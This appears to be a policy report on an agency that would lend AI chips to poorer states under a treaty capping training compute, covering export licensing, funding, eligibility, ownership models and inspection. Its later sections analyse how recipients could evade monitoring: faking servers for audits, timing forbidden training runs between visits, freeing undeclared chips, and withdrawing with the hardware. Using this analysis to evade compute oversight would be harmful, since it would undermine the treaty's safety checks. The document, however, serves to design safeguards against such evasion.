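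The declaration sets up five working groups, including one on adopting advanced AI and one on technology security. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), it addresses economic coercion and unauthorised transfers of technology without naming China. It imposes no immediate trade restrictions and gives no one, including its signers, a right to chips. The State Department also wants to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but that money is for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress had provided.

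Singapore's experience suggests that joining does not guarantee easier access to chips, so a state that joins mainly to escape licensing could be disappointed. Singapore signed the declaration on the same day that BIS announced the rule naming it as a country with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Washington had some reason for both decisions, because companies in a friendly country can still pass chips on.

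Such an alliance is much quicker to build than a universal agency. It needs no agreement with China, and it includes several of the countries that control the supply chain, though neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed the declaration. Its members can also share intelligence about smugglers that they would not give to an agency with Chinese staff. Its weakness is that it excludes many countries. None of the ten signers is in Africa or Latin America, and most are rich. A poor state could follow every safety rule in a treaty and still not qualify, because membership depends on its relations with the United States.

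China objects to the whole arrangement. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls it an "exclusive small circle" and accuses the signers of politicising and blockading the supply chain. The newspaper belongs to China's science ministry, so this is close to an official view. The article suggests that China would see a supply agency controlled by the same ten governments as part of the blockade, whatever its treaty promised about safety.

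### Chinese chips

The agency could try to escape American control by buying from Huawei, whose Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. A thousand chips would be a small order for Huawei, but a large programme would be much harder to supply. In a November 2026 analysis, Epoch AI attributed the gap between Huawei's Horinger data centre and the largest American one to chips. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones need more energy for the same work. Chinese companies already want more chips than they can get, so the agency would be asking Beijing to export scarce hardware while Chinese laboratories went short.

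American law could still affect the agency if it bought Chinese chips. In May 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that several of Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made with American technology in breach of its rules, and that anyone who used them without permission, in any country, risked penalties. A government might ignore that warning, but an agency that also bought from Nvidia could not safely do so. China also has export controls and could attach conditions to its chips, as the United States does.

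Having two suppliers would still give the agency some independence. If the United States refused an export licence for political reasons, the recipient could take a smaller or slower Chinese cluster. But Huawei's chips run different software, so the universities' programs would need adapting, and the agency would have to learn to check a second kind of attestation and stock a second set of spare parts. Inspectors would also have to express the capacity of both kinds of chip in H100-equivalents. Otherwise, a state could keep disputing whether a thousand Ascends were a fair replacement for a thousand H100s.

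### A treaty promise that didn't remove controls

The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have argued for decades about whether the treaty's promise of trade overrides national export controls. Article XI forbids members to maintain restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the Convention and would hinder peaceful trade in chemicals. It also requires members to review their existing trade rules to make them consistent with the treaty. A government that had given up chemical weapons and admitted inspectors could easily conclude that it was entitled to buy chemicals freely.

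Many supplier states belong to the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that began in 1985, after Iraq had made chemical weapons with materials from foreign companies. Each participant licenses exports of the chemicals and equipment on common lists, and participants tell each other about refusals so that a buyer can't simply go to another country. The controls also apply to exports to members of the Convention, so Germany or Australia can refuse to license chemical equipment for a state in good standing with the OPCW.

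Iran and other non-aligned states have long complained that the Australia Group's export controls break Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The group's participants reply that the Convention also forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons, and that they can't keep this promise without checking what they export. Both sides can find support in the text, because Article XI bars trade restrictions "incompatible" with the Convention's obligations but the treaty leaves each government to judge its own controls. In August 1992, shortly before the Convention opened for signature, Australia said on the group's behalf that participants would review their measures with the aim of removing them for members in full compliance. The group still exists, and India, once a critic of such arrangements, joined it in 2018.

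An AI treaty that promised "fair access to computing equipment" would raise the same dispute. The recipient would cite its clean inspection record, and the supplier its duty to prevent dangerous AI. The drafters would have to state which export controls the promise overrides, for which goods, and whether the licensing officer must accept the agency's finding of compliance. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would avoid some of this by tying exports to that finding.

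### Legal routes for agency shipments

The agency could begin by applying for ordinary licences case by case, which needs no new law. BIS would know the destination, the user and the purpose, and could add conditions after reading the agency's inspection plan. But the procedure would be slow and unpredictable, and a delivery could fail after the recipient had put up a building. The agency could reduce this risk by not signing a project agreement until it had one licence covering delivery, repairs, spare parts and return. It would still need new permission if it later moved the chips to a country on one of the lists.

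An approved-recipient status would replace many of these decisions with one. In 2024 the United States opened its validated end-user programme to foreign data centres, which allows a centre that passes a security review to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS could give the agency a similar status and let it deliver to any facility that met an agreed standard. This would suit an agency that made many small deliveries. BIS would probably demand a right to inspect the sites itself, which some members would dislike, and it could withdraw the status at any time. The short life of the AI Diffusion Rule is a good reason to ask for a notice period and a guarantee that recipients can keep chips already delivered.

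A treaty exemption would protect the agency best against a change of policy. Supplier states would promise to license the agency's shipments automatically, or to exempt them from licensing, as long as the recipient was in compliance. Congress would almost certainly have to change American law, and it is unlikely to give up control over chips while it is adding new restrictions. Supplier states would also want an emergency right to stop a delivery. If they could use it whenever they saw a security risk, the exemption would amount to case-by-case licensing. The treaty would therefore need to limit how long a stoppage could last and have someone outside the supplier's government review it.

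Taiwan makes this route harder still. It manufactures most of the chips, but an exemption that bound only the treaty's members would not bind Taiwan. It isn't a member of the United Nations, most governments don't recognise it as a state, and China would oppose its joining the treaty. The IAEA faced a similar difficulty when Taiwan lost its place there in the early 1970s, but inspectors still visit Taiwan's reactors under arrangements that involve the United States. An AI agency could try something similar, such as a contract with Taiwan's authorities that avoids the question of statehood.

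If governed chips were easier to license, the exemption would apply to the hardware instead of the agency. In its 2023 rule, BIS asked for proposals for chips that could be exempt from the licence requirement because their design prevented large training runs. The proposed limit on links between chips comes from this request, which gave the example of a sealed set of up to 256 chips with only slow links to the outside. The chips would recognise each other by cryptographic signatures, with the keys stored in tamperproof hardware. The invented country's cluster would be split into four such sets, enough for language tests and training modest models.

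One set of 256 H100s running at 40% of its maximum speed would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about four months, so the agency would still have to inspect. BIS asked how hard such designs would be to circumvent, how long they would take to bring to market, what they would cost and whether anyone would buy them, but it created no exemption. The agency's orders would be a small part of the demand for these chips. Manufacturers would have a much stronger reason to build them if every customer in a restricted country could buy them without a licence, and the agency could then buy the same product.

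## Funding, eligibility, ownership and inspection

Once it had its licences, the agency would still have to pay for the chips, choose who got them and keep track of them until it took them back. Researchers have estimated the prices fairly well but have written much less about what the agency should do if a state breaks the agreement.

### What the money would buy

Meta's data centre at Aiken is a convenient guide to current prices. By November 2026 it had cost about $4.9 billion for 147,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly $33,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. That is $38 million per megawatt of computing equipment, the same as the estimate for a typical one-gigawatt site in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The price should therefore include the building, the substation and the cables, because Epoch AI's cost model counts them along with the servers.

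Running such a site costs about $0.9 million a year per megawatt. Roughly two-thirds of this is electricity, priced at the model's American rate of 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour. An H100-equivalent at Aiken draws a little under 0.9 kilowatts, so it costs about $800 a year to run. Buying one and running it for five years costs about $37,000.

| Budget | Capacity, including five years' running costs | Power for the equipment | Share of the largest commercial cluster | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP at 40% of maximum speed |
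|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2,700 H100-equivalents | 2.4 MW | 0.2% | 11 days |
| $1 billion | 27,000 H100-equivalents | 24 MW | 1.8% | 26 hours |

The invented country's cluster would cost about $33 million to install and $0.8 million a year to run. A budget of $100 million would pay for fewer than three such clusters, and $1 billion would pay for 27.

These figures could easily be wrong by a third or more. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates power to within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time. Prices also vary with the chips. By the same calculation, an H100-equivalent costs $27,000 at Anthropic's Lake Mariner site, which uses Google's chips, $48,000 at the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic, and $79,000 at Huawei's Horinger site. An agency that bought Chinese chips to escape American controls might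 get less than half as much computing power for its money.

A small buyer would probably pay more than Meta does. Chips were scarce in 2026, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in the price of renting an H100. Electricity is also much more expensive in some countries. At 30 cents a kilowatt-hour, the hypothetical country's electricity bill would rise from about $0.5 million to $1.9 million a year.

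A private programme in Africa suggests that delay could be as big a problem as price. Cassava Technologies planned to spend up to $720 million on AI data centres in five African countries, TechCentral reported. It aimed to install 12,000 Nvidia GPUs over three to four years, with the first 3,000 running in South Africa by June 2025, according to Verdict. In May 2026 the Cape Town site was still preparing to go live, according to Billionaires.Africa's *Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa's Cassava plans 20MW Joburg AI factory* (2026). Cassava had money and Nvidia's cooperation, and it didn't have to negotiate a safeguards agreement first.

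The agency could not hope to match the largest commercial cluster, Colossus 2, which has 1.475 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site's cost at $35.8 billion in August, when it was smaller. At the same price per H100-equivalent, the present site would cost about $47 billion. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Equipment that cost the agency $1 billion would then amount to 0.7% of the largest site.

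But $1 billion worth of chips in one place could still reach the training ceiling in MIRI's drafts in little more than a day. If the same chips were divided among 27 countries, each country's cluster would take about a month, which would give inspectors far more time to notice the training run. The agency could therefore reduce the danger by keeping each cluster small.

### Where the money might come from

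The largest relevant UN proposal is about the same size. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Secretary-General Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. He sorted countries into five tiers, from tier 0, where countries have weak infrastructure and almost no AI expertise, to tier 4, where they train their own large models. The fund would move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. A tier 1 country typically has some basic computing equipment in its universities or government institutions.

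The $3 billion fund would buy little hardware for each country. The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, landlocked or small islands. If the fund divided the money equally among them and spent it all on compute, each could buy and run fewer than 900 H100-equivalents for five years. The money also has to cover skills, data, models and national planning. Guterres suggested that the poorest countries start with a minimal amount of local compute and use cloud services for the rest, which is sensible at these prices.

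The fund would rely on voluntary contributions from governments and foundations. Guterres also suggested that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. To raise $1 billion at those rates, the platforms would need between $2 trillion and $10 trillion of such transactions. His precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006.

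Another option is a model used in vaccine finance. Donor governments make binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds against the pledges, and the money is available at once. This model is poorly suited to chips, because donors would still be paying for them long after the agency had scrapped them, but it would suit buildings and power lines, which last longer.

None of this money was available by late 2026. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, which tracks the request for financing options, marks its milestone as completed because Guterres submitted the report. A year later, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, he was still urging guaranteed access for developing countries, according to allAfrica's *From Ai to 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The second dialogue is due in May 2027. Other funding promises may be no firmer. The United Nations notes that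 a summit on Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund, but that several recent announcements did not make clear where the money would come from.

Voluntary funding is a particular problem for an agency that lends hardware, because its clients need replacements every few years. If a vaccination campaign loses its donors, the children it has already reached are still protected, but a university with a five-year-old cluster and no replacement keeps only what its staff have learned. The agency should probably set aside money for the running costs and part of the replacement cost before it approves a project, even if this means fewer projects.

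### Who qualifies

An application would have to pass five tests, covering the country's AI rules, the security of the site, the electricity supply, the staff and the project itself. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) similarly sets out what a recipient state needs to have in place before technology is transferred, and combines the transfer with measures against the spread of dangerous capabilities.

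The test of domestic rules is the hardest to set fairly. The agency needs someone in the country with the legal power to enter the building, demand the logs and punish an operator who breaks the agreement. A short regulation covering only the supplied equipment would be enough to begin with, so the country doesn't need a complete AI law. Requiring a national AI strategy would exclude most of the states that most need help. According to the UN, 59% of its member states had no such strategy in 2024, and among the least developed countries the figure was 84%.

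Agency staff would check security by looking at locks, guards, network connections and who has administrator accounts. The risks include theft by outsiders, who may want the models on the machine more than the chips. A university that leaves its server room open to students would have to restrict access, and the agency might have to pay for a secure door.

Electricity is easier to check. Epoch AI adds 20–50% to the computing equipment's power draw for cooling and other overheads. The supply also has to be steady. A power cut stops a training job, though operators can restart it from the last saved copy, and frequent cuts can damage the equipment. Some applicants would need batteries or a generator before chips.

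Training could partly solve the problem of meeting the staff test. The invented country would need perhaps a dozen people who can run a cluster, and they can earn much more abroad. The UN suggests offering graduates incentives to stay and bringing in experts from the diaspora. The agency could train the operators on its own remote machines while the building went up, and send the chips only after the team had run a few jobs successfully.

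Finally, the applicant has to describe the project precisely enough that an inspector can tell if the work departs from the description. "AI for national development" would be too vague. The universities could state that they will test named models in the national language, then train a model with up to seven billion parameters on a listed collection of texts. They could also estimate the number of operations each job will require.

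When a state fails a test, the agency should do more than refuse it. It could list what the state needs to fix, fund some of that work, and hold the state's place in the queue for a year.

### Dividing a small supply

Far more states would qualify than the agency could equip. Suppose it has one cluster left and three applicants. The first is the invented country. The second is a rich country of five million people with a strict AI regulator, excellent security and several thousand chips of its own. The third has 150 million people, no chips, frequent power cuts and a seat on the agency's council.

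If the agency allocates by need, the cluster goes to the first or the third, depending on whether the agency counts countries or people. The UN's fund would work this way and start with tiers 0 and 1. But the neediest states are also the least able to keep a cluster running and secure, so some clusters would stand idle.

If the agency allocates hardware by safety record, the second country gets it. This is the least risky choice but also the least useful, because that country could buy its own chips. Safety records are also hard to compare. A state that has never had compute has had no chance to misuse it, so its clean record is little evidence that it would use compute safely.

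Allocating hardware by political weight would favour the third country. This would look like favouritism, but the argument for it is respectable. A treaty that limits training depends on the states that could break it, and losing a large regional power would do more damage than losing a small state. However, other states would quickly learn that threatening to leave is effective.

A reasonable compromise is to make safety a pass-or-fail test, rank the states that pass by need, and limit what any one state can hold. Without the limit, a state with three approved projects could link the three machines. For the UN's fund, Guterres proposed a steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients, with public records of its decisions and independent technical panels to assess proposals. The hardware agency could copy this. Politics would still influence the committee, but the public records would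 show when it overruled a panel.

### Four ways to hold the equipment

The agency could give the chips away, lease them, run them itself in the recipient state, or let the recipient remotely use machines located elsewhere. Each arrangement gives control to different people.

| Form | Who can switch it off | Who can seize it | Who can inspect it | Who repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of ownership | Recipient | Recipient; possibly its creditors | Agency, as far as the agreement allows | Recipient, with the manufacturer's help |
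| Lease | Recipient; agency only if the chips are built for it | Recipient in practice, though the agency owns it | Agency, as owner and under the agreement | Agency's contractor, or recipient's staff under supervision |
| Agency-run centre in the recipient state | Agency; recipient can cut the electricity | Recipient, if it breaks its promise to leave the premises alone | Agency staff daily, and separate inspectors | Agency staff |
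| Remote use of agency computers | Agency or the host country | Host country | Agency and, under its own law, the host country | Agency staff |

Transfer of ownership is the simplest arrangement and the most popular with recipients. The recipient government can plan around the hardware, borrow against it and keep it if relations with the agency go bad. After delivery, the agency has little control beyond its inspection rights and its ability to withhold the next shipment, but it saves the expense of insuring and repairing the hardware.

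A lease strengthens the agency's legal claim to the hardware and suits the short life of the chips. The agency could take back the old cluster when it delivers the new one, so a recipient that refused to return the old cluster would risk losing its replacement. But the recipient would still have physical control of the hardware during the lease, and the agency would be responsible for thousands of parts in dozens of countries.

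If the agency ran a centre in the recipient state, its staff could stop a suspicious job within minutes. The host government would sign an agreement not to enter the premises, as governments commonly do for embassies and international organisations. The government could still cut off the power or ignore the agreement. The agency would also be inspecting its own employees, so the inspectors should report to someone other than the centre's manager.

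Such a centre is expensive for a small cluster. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. If each costs $150,000 a year, the post costs $750,000, nearly as much as running a thousand chips. A regional centre with ten times as many chips would need only a few more staff.

Remote use gives the agency the most control and the recipient the least. MIRI's notes on the If Anyone Builds It website describe a variation more favourable to the user. Large data centres would stay where they are, privately owned and monitored. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre, but they would still own the chips and use them remotely. Several neighbouring states could similarly keep leased or purchased chips in a centre they own jointly, and use them remotely.

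The legal work on shared centres has barely begun. A project on Manifund, a website for funding research and charitable work, set out to write a framework for regional compute that several countries would jointly finance. Its budget was $23,000, including $5,000 for a session at an international forum.

The invented country would do best to start with remote use for the language tests, then move to a lease when the universities are ready to train a model or the health ministry wants to keep patient records in the country. By then the agency would have a year or two of usage records, which are better evidence than anything in the application. It could grant full ownership only of seals, cameras and other equipment that would be of little use to anyone who diverted it.

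### Keeping track after delivery

Safeguards begin with an inventory. Wasil and colleagues suggest that every chip have a unique identifier, which inspectors check against the declared list. The agency would record the serial numbers at the factory, check them again on arrival and note which server each chip went into. It also has to list spare chips, which are especially easy to lose.

The agreement should name every room that may contain supplied equipment. It should also keep supplied chips apart from the recipient's own, to avoid the confusion that mixed fuel caused at CIRUS. A locked cage with its own electricity meter would be enough. MIRI's draft discourages putting AI chips together with any other computers, but its notes say this is not strictly necessary and may be too inconvenient.

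Opening every server on every visit would interrupt the universities' work, so inspectors would usually check a random sample. If sixty of the thousand chips are missing or fake, checking fifty at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If only six are, the chance is about 27%. To detect such small losses reliably, inspectors would need to open more servers or rely on attestations for the rest.

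Seals reduce the need for inspectors to open equipment. The IAEA uses tamper-evident seals with unique identifiers on nuclear material, and Wasil and colleagues cite them as the most important precedent for inspecting hardware in detail. The agency could put similar seals on server cases and network cabinets. But servers, unlike containers of uranium, need regular repairs. Operators would have to break a seal to replace a faulty part, so the agency would need either a technician on site or a rule requiring someone to film the repair, keep the old part and apply a new numbered seal.

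Visits can be routine, continuous or at short notice. In its notes on monitoring, also on the If Anyone Builds It website, MIRI expects that inspectors would have to stay on site continuously, or the chips would have to be off, until remote monitoring is secure enough to rely on. Continuous inspection makes sense for a site with 100,000 chips, but for one with 1,000 it would roughly double the running costs, as with the agency-run centre. Unannounced visits a few times a year are a more realistic but weaker standard for small clusters.

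Inspectors would spend most of a visit comparing the log of jobs with the approved project, the electricity meter, and the models and papers the universities had produced. Electricity use gives a rough estimate of the total computation, but Wasil and colleagues caution that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. An operator can also falsify logs, so the machine should send a copy of each day's log to storage that the operator can't alter. The inspectors should also talk privately to the staff, so that a forged log would have to match what a dozen engineers remember as well as the meter and the seals.

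When the chips grow old, the agency has to decide whether to move them, destroy them or leave them where they are. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt site costs about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts three years, and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Old chips can still run trained models, so the agency could often extend a lease instead of ending it. If it removes the chips, the universities should first destroy or erase the disks in front of an inspector. Chips for scrap go through a shredder, and the agency removes their serial numbers from the list.

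### Protecting secrets

Some inspectors may be spies, and recipients will worry about this. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to establish that no forbidden training is happening, but not enough to learn exactly what tasks the machine performs. In practice, inspectors could see the length of each job, the number of chips and the traffic between them, but not the data or the finished model. They could read the logs on a computer that stays in the building and take away only their conclusions.

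This would sometimes be too little to settle a suspicion. For each large job, the operator could also deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the program and data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The fingerprint alone reveals nothing about their contents. In a dispute, the operator would show the files to a few inspectors whom both sides accept, and they would check that the fingerprint matches. Companies that rent time on the cluster would have the same protection.

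Military sites are harder to inspect. Under MIRI's draft, the agency could use different methods at different sites, so that armies and intelligence services would face less intrusive monitoring. According to the draft's notes, states might see this as unfair, especially if a few countries controlled the decisions. An agency that supplies the hardware can avoid much of the problem by refusing to put any on military sites. It would still have to make sure that soldiers weren't using the university's machine over the network.

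The agency would have to guard its own records carefully, so inspectors should see only the files for the sites they visit. A recipient might also have the right to reject particular inspectors, but not so many that visits stopped.

### Breach, suspension and return

The people who find the facts should not choose the penalty. Inspectors could report within a few days, and the recipient could then reply. A panel of technical experts would decide whether there had been a breach, and the council of member states would choose the response in a vote that excludes the recipient.

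The voting rule could easily matter more than the evidence against a state. If the council needs two-thirds of the votes to suspend a state, a state whose allies hold more than a third cannot be suspended. The treaty could reverse the rule, so that a suspension the panel recommends takes effect unless two-thirds of the council vote against it. The World Trade Organization uses a stronger version, in which members adopt a ruling on a trade dispute unless all of them agree to reject it. Powerful states would probably resist such a rule for themselves but might accept it for borrowed equipment.

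The amount of notice depends on the breach. Wasil and colleagues leave enforcement to later research but suggest that the response be proportionate to the violation, with a weaker one for small-scale smuggling than for an illegal training run. A state that files a late declaration might get a warning and thirty days to correct it. A state with missing chips might have a week to produce them, with no new deliveries in the meantime. If a forbidden training run is suspected, a month's notice would leave time to finish it, so the agency's director would need the power to order an immediate stop, with a council vote within two weeks to confirm or cancel the order.

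Recipients also need some protection against mistaken orders. In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) urged the G7 group of rich democracies to set up "enforceable guarantees" of safe and durable access to compute, data, models and platforms. For a hardware loan, this could mean written reasons for each order, a quick appeal to someone outside the agency, and compensation if the order was wrong. The agency could also keep a few chips on for essential services while the rest are off.

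If the state refuses to comply, the agency's options depend largely on where the chips are. The agency can close a remote account at once. It can stop the machines in its own centre for as long as its staff can get into the building. It can call for the return of a leased cluster in a university, as the IAEA can with nuclear material, but it has no police to collect the cluster.

The agency's remaining means are indirect. It could stop sending spare parts, ask the manufacturer to end software support, and circulate the serial numbers so that no member buys or repairs the chips. It could also ask supplier states to refuse the country new licences, and charge the country for the delay. A $33 million cluster that lasts five years loses about $18,000 of its value a day, so the charge for a six-month refusal should be at least $3.3 million. A poor country may not pay, but a development bank could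 guarantee the sum in advance and recover it from later loans.

MIRI's notes discuss destroying chips if a state keeps violating the treaty, and point out that gathering them in declared sites makes this easier. Other states are very unlikely to attack a university over a thousand chips, so the threat would be credible only for much larger clusters. The agency would do better to limit its possible losses by staging its deliveries, as the suppliers planned to do in North Korea. The UN's proposal also includes grants that pay out only as a country reaches agreed targets. If the invented country received 250 chips at a time, with an inspection before each new batch, a refusal to be inspected after the first delivery would cost the agency about $8 million.

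## How supplied chips could be diverted, and how soon it would show

A recipient state could use supplied chips to advance forbidden work in four ways. It could take them off the site, keep them there but run forbidden jobs on them, use them only for permitted work and so free its other chips for forbidden jobs, or leave the agreement and keep them. A careful inspection should reveal missing chips, and a withdrawal is obvious at once. But a forbidden training run could start and finish between two monthly visits, and no inspection of the supplied chips would show what the state was doing with its other chips.

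### Taking the chips away

Inventories, seals, attestations and location checks help the agency notice missing chips. If each chip has to send a signed report every day, the agency can tell within a day if one is missing. Without such reports, the agency has to wait for the next inspection, and the inspectors have to do more than count the chips.

Counting servers failed to expose the diversion alleged in the largest American smuggling case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and that the defendants had many of them sent on to China. It also alleges that when the manufacturer carried out an audit in August 2025, the defendants showed it dummy servers that didn't work.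 According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the auditors recorded 2,107 machines. An inspector who switched on a random sample and checked each chip's signature would probably have discovered the fraud, because a dummy has no secret key to sign with.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists several ways a state might hide a diversion, including dummy fuel, false records and material borrowed from another site for the length of an inspection. An AI agency could guard against borrowed chips by checking each chip's identity as well as the total number, and by visiting all of a country's sites on the same day.

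### Running forbidden jobs on site

If the chips stay in place, the agency has to rely on logs, meters, attestations and interviews. How quickly these have to work depends on how long a forbidden training run takes:

Time in seconds = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 9.9 × 10^14 × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves in practice. At 40% utilisation, the invented country's thousand chips perform about 4 × 10^17 operations a second. They would take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's drafts ban training.

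| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |
| 60 | 7 weeks | 16 months | 13 years |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

A skilled team could be faster. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50% utilisation in their cost estimates. On those assumptions, a thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days.

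Yearly inspections are therefore far too slow to catch such a run in progress, since the thousand-chip cluster could finish twelve of them between visits. Monthly visits on fixed dates are hardly better, because a 29-day run can just fit between two visits. Surprise visits help, but they can still easily miss the run. If the agency makes four visits a year at random times, the chance that at least one falls during a 29-day run is about 27%. With twelve visits it is 62%. If the cluster has 10,000 chips and the run takes three days, even twelve visits give only a 9% chance.

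Inspectors can discover a run after it has finished if the records survive. Electricity readings won't help much if the cluster is normally busy, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other computing as AI training. Daily copies of the job log would shorten the delay in detection from months to days. Belfield also describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The test doesn't reveal the content of the chip's work to the auditor.

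### Freeing the state's other chips

Suppose another recipient already owns a thousand chips, which it uses for weather forecasts and hospital records, and the agency lends it a thousand more for the same kind of work. The state moves its existing work to the borrowed chips and trains a forbidden model on its own. More frequent visits to the supplied site wouldn't reveal the training, because nothing forbidden happens there and the log is genuine. The training also wouldn't break the agreement if it covers only the supplied chips.

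A supplied cluster can also free money. A government that had set aside $33 million for a language cluster could accept one from the agency and spend the money on undeclared chips. The invented country has no other chips, so it can't free any for forbidden work until it buys some.

Nuclear inspectors learned about this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when they discovered a large secret weapons programme, parts of which were close to research sites that the IAEA had been inspecting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). The IAEA now draws one of two conclusions about a state with safeguards on all its nuclear material. The weaker is that the material the state declared has stayed in peaceful use. The stronger is that all its nuclear material has, which requires the IAEA to look for undeclared material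 and activities across the whole country. For 2024, the IAEA reached the stronger conclusion for 75 states and only the weaker one for 92, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

To reach the stronger conclusion, a supply agency would have to make recipients declare all their AI chips and open every site that housed them. It would also need ways to look for undeclared chips. Wasil and colleagues list several that don't require the state's permission, including satellite and infrared images, customs records, reports of large payments, and insiders who come forward.

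Diverted chips would be hardest to detect at small sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 5,000 H100s need about six megawatts, and that a state could probably hide a cluster of that size. Such a cluster can perform 10^24 FLOP in six days. Hiding one is also getting easier, because the computing performance of chips per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same computing capacity would need only about a quarter of the electricity after three years.

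*Mechanisms to Verify* therefore recommends tracking chips rather than looking for buildings. If governments controlled every new sale, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when a state joined. A supply agency that tracked only its own deliveries would not have this advantage. To gain it, the agency would need something like the registry Belfield proposes, which would give every advanced chip a unique identity and record each owner.

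### Leaving the agreement and keeping the chips

A state that withdraws and keeps its chips doesn't need to hide them. Other governments would still know from past inspections how much compute it has. The invented country could train a model at the limit within 29 days of the inspectors leaving. If it had to give twelve months' notice, as in MIRI's drafts, and the chips ran unmonitored during that time, they could perform about twelve times as much computation as that training run needs. Inspections would therefore have to continue until the agency had collected the chips or switched them off.

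Expiring licences could be especially useful here, if engineers can make them tamper-resistant. A state that left the agency just after a renewal could run only the operations the agency had already authorised. For a thousand chips, that is about 10^24 FLOP with monthly licences and a quarter of that with weekly ones.

### The IAEA's detection goals

The IAEA plans its inspections around a deadline and an amount of nuclear material called the significant quantity, which it defines as roughly how much a state would need before the possibility of its making a bomb "cannot be excluded". The significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%. These figures allow for losses in manufacture. At each site, inspectors try to establish that nobody has diverted a significant quantity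 during the accounting period, which is usually a year.

The deadline matters because a state might take a significant quantity all at once. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into the metal parts of a bomb, one to three months if the material was inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months if it started with low-enriched uranium. The usual detection targets are one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for these materials in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA can relax the targets for states where it has concluded there is no undeclared material.

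Even this standard does not guarantee a warning. A state with plutonium metal could finish the parts two or three weeks before the one-month target expired. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high, which would put the plutonium figure at one kilogram. The American think tank FDD (2017) also notes that missing an inspection goal is not in itself evidence of diversion.

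### A significant quantity of compute

The training formula implies that 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation takes roughly 80 H100s running for a year, or about 970 running for a month. The agency could treat 80 chip-years as its significant quantity and inspect often enough that no site could use that much between checks. Yearly checks would be enough for a site with fewer than 80 chips, monthly checks for up to 970, and weekly checks for about 4,000. A site with 10,000 chips would need a check every three days, which in practice means continuous monitoring.

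This would be a usable standard for small clusters, but it is weaker than the nuclear one because the computation done on stolen chips accumulates. A state that takes four kilograms of plutonium still has only half a significant quantity ten years later. Sixty stolen chips perform half of 10^24 FLOP in eight months and all of it in sixteen, so the agency can't dismiss a small loss.

The compute limit is also partly a guess. Experts dispute the plutonium figure, but it has a basis in physics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training produces particularly dangerous abilities, so they chose a low limit. Any fixed limit also weakens over time, because better algorithms and data let developers get more ability from the same compute. By the time an agreement takes effect, a model trained at the limit will be more capable than one trained with the same compute today,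 perhaps much more.

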